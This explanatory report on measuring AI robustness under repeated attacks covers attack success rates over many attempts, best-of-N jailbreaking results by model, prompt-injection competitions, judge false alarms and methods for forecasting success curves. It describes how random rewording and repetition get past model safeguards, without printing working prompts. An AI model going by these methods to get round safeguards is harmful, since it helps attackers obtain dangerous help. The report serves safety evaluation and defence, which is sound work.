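# Average and weakest-link robustness of AI systems that face many attempts

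## What is the difference between average and weakest-link robustness?

The robustness of an AI system is its ability to behave safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when someone is trying to make it cause harm. Average robustness is the share of requests or attacks that the system handles safely. Weakest-link robustness is how safely it behaves where it is most likely to fail. The two can differ widely. Suppose a language model gives harmful help on 1% of attempts to get it. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail, but someone who can keep trying needs only one success and has an even chance of getting it within 69 tries.

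The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as submitting prompts designed to bypass a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. A prompt that does this is a jailbreak. A safeguard is any measure that stops harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse, filtering what it reads or writes, or banning an account. A monitor is a classifier or a second model that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and flags suspected harm. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by sending emails or editing files, also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. A human or machine judge then decides whether each attempt succeeded.

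### What the success rates count

Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set on which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the ASR counts requests rather than attacks. A tester can therefore raise it by allowing more attempts at each request.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for this distinction. In each attempt, an attacker produces a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for none. ASR@1 is the expected share of requests that score a 1 on a single attempt. ASR@N is the expected share that score at least one 1 in N attempts.

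Confusing the two leads to bad comparisons. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for a rival on the same model, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each request (eight samples under each of 49 settings), while the rival's 31% was based on one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two percentages cannot show which attack is better.

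Worst-case robustness depends on the most harmful attack rather than an average over attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as 1 − sup Risk(a, f), where f is the model, a is an attack, and sup Risk(a, f) is the highest risk that any admissible attack poses. The result depends on the choice of which attacks are admissible and how many attempts one attack may contain. Red-teaming cannot measure worst-case robustness directly, because testers try only some of the attacks. The worst attack they find gives an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

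### How a 1% failure rate compounds

Let p be the per-attempt success probability for one particular request. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 1% of success, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 459. For small p, the chance reaches 50% after about 0.69/p attempts. If a developer reduces p to 0.1%, an attacker needs 693 attempts instead of 69 to have a 50% chance. This is a real gain, but Feng and colleagues note that attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

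The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is fixed, but real attempts often violate both assumptions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), near-duplicate prompts, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves. The paper recommends that testers fix a series of attempt budgets in advance and report the result at each, so that nobody can pick a flattering point afterwards.

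Repeating a harmful request can succeed even when the attacker uses no other technique. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to the small open-weight model Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with an ordinary setting for the randomness of its answers. With one answer to each request, their judges found no successes. With 100 answers to each, a judge built on the Qwen3 model found at least one success on half of the requests, and the researchers, reading the answers informally themselves, put the figure at about 42%. This was a single run on one old, small model, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems, but the result does show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request.

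The same experiment shows that the measured success rate depends on the judge. A crude judge, which only checked that refusal phrases were absent, gave a success rate of 100%, while a trained classifier gave 80%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A judge's mistakes accumulate over many attempts just as a model's do, so a high ASR@N can be partly an artefact of N. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for jailbreaks, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one jailbreak among 100 harmless answers to the same request.

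### The same average with different tails

Two hypothetical systems are each tested on the same 100 harmful requests. In system A, every request succeeds on 1% of attempts. In system B, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do.

| | System A: 1% on every request | System B: one certain failure |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 1% | 1% |
| ASR@100 | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that one pass over all 100 requests finds a failure | 63% | 100% |
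| Expected number of failures in that pass | 1 | 1 |
| Highest per-attempt success probability | 1% | 100% |

A tester who reports only ASR@1 cannot distinguish A from B. But an attacker who wants one particular piece of help and has 100 tries will probably get it from A and almost certainly not from B. An attacker who would accept any of the 100 pieces of help can count on getting one from B by asking for each once.

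More generally, for a given average, making requests more unequal in difficulty lowers ASR@N and raises the chance that trying every request once produces at least one failure. Systems A and B are the two extremes. Finding and blocking the bad request fixes B, whereas A has no single weakness to fix.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They ran 100 harmful requests through two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, sampling 49 answers to each request under each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for many others, and 49 attempts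 are enough to make at least one success likely even when the chance per attempt is small.

For the same reason, the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested simple random alterations of the prompt against GPT-4.1-mini and compared them with a specialised attack called ADV-LLM. The random alterations did worse on one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

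A model's average risk and tail risk can also differ without an attacker. *SHARP* (2026) scored models for social harms such as bias and compared their mean risk with the mean over the worst 5% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very slightly lower overall mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 versus 0.46), but a modestly higher mean on the worst 5% (3.78 versus 3.50).

### Many attempts, many requests, many targets

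"Many tries" can mean three things, and each calls for its own measure.

Many attempts at one request is the case of an attacker with a fixed goal, and ASR@N describes it.

Many requests is the case of a developer who worries about any failure anywhere. Here Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate two quantities. Give each request i its own probability p_i of producing the harmful behaviour. The worst-query risk is the largest p_i in the set. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n requests, each sent once, goes wrong:

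1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

System A has a worst-query risk of 1% and an aggregate risk of 63% over its 100 requests, so a system can be likely to fail somewhere even when no single request is likely to cause a failure. This matters because, as Jones and colleagues observe, test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that a supposedly safe model's rare harmful outputs would in many cases still occur at the scale of deployment.

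Public competitions combine the two cases, since participants make many attempts at many tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed on 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it at least once on 13 of 37 tasks, or 35%. A buyer who saw only one of these numbers would judge the model very differently depending on which it was.

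If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the 37 tasks, and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 tasks. They broke 13, so the failures were clustered, with some tasks much weaker than the average and others much stronger. Uneven effort and the reuse of successful attacks would also produce some clustering. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which the defenders did worse. Roughly 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced over 62,000 successes, about 3%, and every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour that the attackers targeted.

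These figures come from motivated people, who in the 2026 contest could also see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack. Real attackers seldom can, so multiplying 0.5% by the number of emails an agent reads in a day would not give a valid forecast.

In the many-targets case, the attacker doesn't care which system they compromise. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models as agents with no added defence. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 0% of the time against the other three. The average is 12%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the four. The relevant rate in that test is 0% for a company that has deployed one of the three robust models, but 48% for an attacker who can choose among all four.

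Newer models show a similar split. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested models against more than 60 common jailbreaks and automatic combinations of them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to many universal jailbreaks, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. Only six months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had called progress on worst-case robustness slow. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that persistent attackers using known methods don't always succeed, though they cover only the jailbreaks tested. The robustness of these two models also does little to stop an attacker who is willing to use a different one, but how far one weak system endangers the rest depends on what an attacker gains by breaking it.

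### When the average is enough

The average failure rate is a good measure when each failure does a small amount of damage and the damages simply add up, as with a customer-service bot that is occasionally rude. The expected number of failures equals the number of attempts multiplied by the average failure rate, however unevenly the failures are distributed, which is why systems A and B have the same expected number of failures in the table. In such cases, the average determines the expected total damage, and the shape of the tail doesn't matter.

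Paul Christiano's essay *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the delay before retraining can take effect (counted in decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. The guarantee is useful only while ρk, the damage possible before anyone can correct the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If a single output can help someone build a weapon, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless. Christiano adds that a situation can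 be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes, because things can also deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that nobody understands.

The average also misleads when an attacker can reuse a successful attack. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. When they re-ran the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded. Counting a reusable attack as one failure among 12,000 attempts badly understates the risk.

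*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for AI agents, because an average could make an agent look fine even if it did catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaved well the other 99%. The paper points to older engineering fields, which set explicit limits for the worst outcomes, such as the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

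That target is also an average, but it is set so low that the total risk stays tolerable over all the hours that aircraft fly. The approach suits faults that occur regardless of how much damage they would do, such as the failure of a worn part. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their study to such faults and to natural variation. The approach works poorly against attackers, who choose the request, the wording and the target, and so may meet a failure rate very different from the one measured in ordinary use.

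## What happens when the same harmful request is tried thousands of times?

In a best-of-N attack, someone makes N varied attempts at the same harmful request and keeps the first that succeeds. Hughes, Price and colleagues tried this on the leading models of the time in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), making up to 10,000 attempts at each request. Their experiment remains the main reference point for ASR@N, the attack success rate after N attempts. Later researchers have run the same attack on other models and questioned how these tests count successes.

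### The best-of-N experiment

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. For each attempt, a program randomly changed surface features of the request, such as capitalization, while keeping it readable to a person. GPT-4o judged the target model's answer, and the program moved on to the next request when GPT-4o reported a success or the attempts ran out. The researchers then read every answer flagged as a success and rejected those GPT-4o had misjudged. They counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive.

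Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain words. The share rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts at each request and to 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%.

| Model (text requests) | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
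| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

These rates would have climbed much faster if all requests were equally hard. A 41% chance of success in 100 attempts means about a 0.5% chance per attempt, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of the requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 attempts succeeded on only 63%. So the requests must differ greatly in difficulty, with some succeeding almost immediately and others still failing after thousands of attempts. Hughes and colleagues also found that models largely agreed on which requests were hard, with rank correlations between models typically 0.6 to 0.8. The success rate follows a curve regular enough that they could use it for forecasting.

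The early successes are also cheap. Making 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the judge, and succeeded on half of them. Continuing to 10,000 attempts cost about $866 and succeeded on another 39%.

Repeated attempts also work when requests are put into images or speech. Hughes and colleagues allowed 7,200 attempts at each request, varying the fonts, colours and layouts of images and the speed, pitch and background noise of speech. Success rates for images ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o, the rate was 56% for images, compared with 87% for text with the same number of attempts. For speech, the rates were 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% on GPT-4o's voice interface. The rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was about 10 percentage points higher for speech than for text, so a developer cannot assume that safety in one medium carries over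 to another.

Two defences that were strong for their time lowered the attack's success rate but did not stop it. One is circuit breaking, which trains a model to produce gibberish instead of harmful content. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against a small Llama model with this training and 94% against one of the same size without it. The other is Cygnet, a commercial system that adds further undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests against Cygnet, but the rate rose to 67% when the researchers also changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

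Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did somewhat better but still failed often. Hughes and colleagues (2025) added OpenAI's o1 to the list of affected models in the NeurIPS conference version of their paper. In a reply under the forum post *Best of N Jailbreaking*, the researchers reported that the attack's success rate after 3,000 attempts was 69% on the smaller o1-mini and nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

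### Varying the wording or just asking again

Some of these successes might have come from repetition alone. To test this, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged. On the strongest text models from each of the three companies, 500 varied attempts succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 identical ones.

They also tested the two sources of chance separately by setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's answers. Repeating an unaltered request then barely raised the success rate, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the wording still worked, although the final success rate on text fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Setting the temperature to 0 therefore protects against repeated requests but does little against reworded ones.

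When the researchers sent each successful prompt another 100 times at the normal temperature, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time overall (30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech). Text prompts that had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked again 46% of the time, compared with 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers found no pattern linking the changes in wording to the content of the request. They concluded that the attack exploits randomness in the system rather than finding dependable weaknesses.

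This unreliability matters little if the attacker needs only one harmful answer, because they already have it. It is more of an obstacle to someone who wants to pass a working prompt to others. It can also mislead a developer checking a reported jailbreak. If the prompt works 20% of the time, a single retest will end in a refusal 80% of the time, and the developer would need 14 retests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

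### Ten thousand answers to an unaltered request

Repeating a request without rewording it is weaker, but with enough attempts it also works on many models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, without using a jailbreak. They first took one greedy answer to each request, meaning that the model always chose the likeliest next piece of text. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

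| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison slightly overstates the effect of repetition because the two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers. A single random answer can be harmful even when the greedy answer is not. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers drew more answers at the same temperature, and that rise can only come from repetition.

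Which model is safer also depends on the number of attempts. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gives harmful answers to more of them. This is probably because Llama has a small chance of answering harmfully on many requests, while Qwen has a larger chance on fewer requests. A safety ranking is therefore incomplete unless it states how many times an attacker can ask.

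Under greedy decoding, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B had failure rates close to those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Over repeated attempts, however, far fewer requests produced a harmful answer from Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, a difference that a single-attempt test would not have shown.

### Attempts that only look different

A success rate over N attempts means little unless the attempts could have turned out differently. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discovered that in part of their experiment they had effectively copied one attempt 100 times. They had sent a model the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The answers still varied slightly because of tiny differences in how the computer processed them in batches, so nothing looked wrong on inspection.

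Identical answers to repeated attempts make a model look more robust than it is, because ASR@100 then stays close to ASR@1 even if the model is weak when its answers vary. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They now recommend checking for copies by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by N, the number of attempts. The median ratio in the main results of the rerun was between 0.97 and 1.

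The check can give a sound test a low score, for example when a filter blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a warning rather than an error. A high score doesn't prove much either, because 100 refusals in slightly different words all count as distinct.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not counting duplicate attempts. Some of the attacks it compares use a fixed set of templates. At temperature 0, an attack with eight templates gets eight attempts at each request, and its score stays the same even if the rules allow 100. Other attacks may have many more useful attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a curve of success against attempts depends as much on the judge and the method of generating attempts as on the model.

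### How the judge's errors multiply

Over many attempts, a judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real successes. Suppose an attack really succeeds on one attempt in 1,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the failures, independently each time. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one real success is under 10%, but the judge will report at least one success 67% of the time. About ten out of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

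Missed successes distort the results much less than false alarms do. If the judge overlooks half of the real successes, the attack appears to need about twice as many attempts. A judge for repeated tests therefore needs a false-alarm rate well below the per-attempt success probability it is meant to measure. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a single-attempt test can invalidate a test with thousands of attempts.

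False alarms help explain why the results of Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-asking experiment ranged from about 42% to 100%, depending on who or what judged the answers. The check for refusal phrases, which gave the 100% figure, also badly misjudged a test in which the researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It counted 96% of the requests as successes, while the stricter judge built on Qwen3 counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

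More sophisticated judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and rated at least a fifth of them harmless. The answers came from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the harmful answers from the harmless ones. This was a hard test, because the sample contained only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

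Best-of-N attacks fare especially badly in the audit. On one small model, Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied the success rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. This is reasonable for a test that stops at the first flagged answer, but it understates what a persistent attacker could do, since the attacker could recognise a false alarm and keep trying. The audit recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request before counting the attack as a success. If half of all flagged answers are harmful, there is a 50% chance that a single one is a false alarm, but only a 3% chance that five independent ones all are.

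The audit also matters for the results of Angell and colleagues, who used the same judge with a somewhat stricter threshold. Some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B may well be false alarms. Random false alarms must have been rare on Olmo-3-7B's answers, however. If the judge had wrongly flagged even one in 10,000 of them at random, 63% of the requests would have appeared broken, but only 17.9% did, which puts the rate below about one in 50,000. The judge may still be less accurate on the other models' answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that repetition uncovers failures.

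A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had a judge assess each jailbreak ten times and counted it only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so the judge's inconsistency caused all of it. They used only ten requests, and requiring unanimity can exclude truly harmful answers. If a judge recognises such an answer 90% of the time, the answer has only a 35% chance of being judged harmful ten times in a row.

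The original best-of-N experiment is more reliable than these later studies because Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged answers by hand. They also screened out answers that were very short or mostly repeated the request. The judge's remaining errors probably made their success rates too low. The program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge reported a success, so if a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken even if thousands of attempts remained. Hughes and colleagues say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N.

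A real attacker also needs some way to find the one useful answer among thousands. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts that differ on this point. In the first, a separate program picks the most promising answer and the judge assesses only that one. In the second, the judge assesses all the answers and counts a success if any of them succeeds. The second method never gives a lower success rate than the first. It suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer. The first may be closer to the situation of an amateur looking for instructions that only an expert could check.

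### Repeated attempts on newer models

Hughes and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Angell and colleagues tested small models. More recent results come from He and colleagues, who allowed 20 best-of-N attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and counted only answers that received their judge's highest score. The attack succeeded on 7% of requests with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

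They also ran a longer test with a different judge, making 100 attempts at each of 200 requests. The success rate was 71% on gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is close to the 49% that Hughes and colleagues found with the same number of attempts, which suggests that the original result did not depend on their particular requests or judge.

The low rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that newer closed models are more robust to random changes in wording, but He and colleagues stopped at 20 attempts on these models, which is too few to tell whether the rates would stay low. In the 2024 experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro also looked fairly robust at first, when 50 attempts succeeded on 8% of the requests, but 10,000 attempts succeeded on 50%.

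A model that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to others. A new attack by He and colleagues, which combines random changes with other known techniques, succeeded within 20 attempts on 85% of requests with GPT-5, 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such rates are not inevitable, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every common jailbreak in the leaderboard test described earlier.

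Thousands of attempts are also harder to make on a commercial service than in most experiments. He and colleagues note that providers limit the rate of requests and may warn or suspend users who keep sending harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left closed models out of its audit partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Open-weight models have no such protection, since anyone who has downloaded one can prompt it as often as their hardware allows. For those models, the results at 10,000 attempts show what an attacker can do today, and later improvements in other models will not change that.

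## Can success over many attempts be predicted from a few?

Making 10,000 attempts at every request in a test set is slow and expensive, so several research teams have tried to predict the attack success rate after N attempts (ASR@N) from far fewer. For attacks that vary a request at random, the predictions are usually good over a tenfold increase in attempts. The teams disagree about larger increases, mainly because they make different assumptions about how many requests are very hard.

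### Why the average rises so slowly

The chance that N independent attempts at one request all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that each attempt at that request succeeds. This shrinks exponentially as N grows. Yet in the best-of-N experiment, all 10,000 attempts failed for 22% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) by reanalysing the best-of-N data and data from language models making repeated attempts at maths problems. For each request or problem, the chance that no attempt had succeeded fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average across them fell slowly because they differed so much in difficulty.

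In a made-up example, a quarter of the requests in a test set have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%.

| Attempts at each request | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | >99.9% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | >99.9% | 63% | 91% |
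| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

Each group breaks quickly once the number of attempts nears 1/p, but the average climbs by only about 24 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have broken, while nearly all those with p well below 1/N have not. At large N, the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest requests, and it hardly matters whether an easier request has a p of 25% or 75%.

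Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law in N, with exponent b, if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The "only if" half needs some mild technical conditions. Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. In their data, every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

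It is less clear why real test sets should have this spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results with a neat pattern. If so, the shape of the curve depends partly on the test set, and real attackers' requests could produce a different shape.

### Forecasting with a power law

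Hughes and colleagues had already described the slow rise in their best-of-N data with a formula:

−log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the researchers fit the constants a and b to each model's results. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight line with slope −b, and the researchers forecast by extending that line.

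The attack success rate (ASR) against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was 41% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. These rates give −log(ASR) values of 0.89 and 0.46, so ten times as many attempts multiplied the value by 0.52. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 0.24, which corresponds to a success rate of 79%. The measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 78%.

Hughes and colleagues tested this systematically by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech, or 4.6 overall. The forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high. On some models, including GPT-4o, the supposedly straight line bent slightly downwards, meaning that the attack succeeded more often than a power law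 would predict.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise this kind of line-fitting in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Ordinary regression treats the points on the line as independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same attempts, and some are much more precise than others. More basically, a power law usually holds only at large N, and the early part of the curve may follow a different pattern.

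Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.05/N^0.1, where the second term comes from a few stubborn requests. The share is 95% after one attempt and 13% after ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot gives a forecast of 0.24% after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about ten times as high, because nearly all the requests left by then are stubborn ones.

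Kazdan and colleagues recommend estimating the spread of difficulty directly from the number of successes on each request, then calculating the curve from that spread. With a total of 10,000 attempts across a whole test set, their forecasts were much closer to the truth than those from line-fitting.

### Deriving the curve from the spread of difficulty

Feng and colleagues use the same idea in their method, SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"). They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). When α is below 1, the density is highest near p = 0, and a smaller α means a larger share of very hard requests.

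Averaging (1 − p)^N over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of unbroken requests:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

The symbol Γ stands for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions: for a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. When N is large, the second bracket is very close to N^(−α), and so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

A request that has survived j attempts is probably harder than average, which also explains why growth slows. Under the Beta distribution, the chance that the next attempt breaks such a request is α/(α+β+j), which falls as j rises.

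If α = 0.4 and β = 4, the first attempt succeeds on 9% of requests (0.4/4.4). After 100 failures, the next attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, and after 1,000 failures it has a 0.04% chance. The formula gives an ASR@100 of about 73% and an ASR@1000 of about 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance of success on each attempt, ASR@100 would be above 99.9%.

For large N, an attacker who wants to halve the unbroken share must multiply the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is 5.7 when α = 0.4. A small α therefore means slow growth. (One remark in the paper has this backwards.)

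Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts at random and used them to predict ASR@1000. The version that worked best combines the estimate of α with the success rate measured after n attempts:

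ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.) The baseline was weak because it treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's largest error was 6 points, for random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

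SABER also explains the reversal described earlier, in which random alterations overtook the specialised attack ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. With one of the judges, the fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random alterations. The fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random alterations. But many requests were nearly impossible for ADV-LLM, so further attempts helped it less. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for random alterations.

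Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks reversed on the small model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, with up to 25 answers per request, did 32 percentage points better than a fictional-scenario attack with one answer. When each attack could produce at most five answers, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

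### Where the Beta distribution fits badly

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. The other three showed signs of having more requests that almost always or almost never broke than the distribution predicts. The forecasts were still reasonably accurate, but Feng and colleagues report that the errors were more often underestimates, which are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates.

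The formula also implies that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows, because a Beta distribution has no requests with p exactly 0. This would be wrong if a filter blocked certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction π of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. However, a finite test cannot easily distinguish the two cases, since a request that has survived 1,000 attempts may be unbreakable or may have a 0.01% chance of success per attempt.

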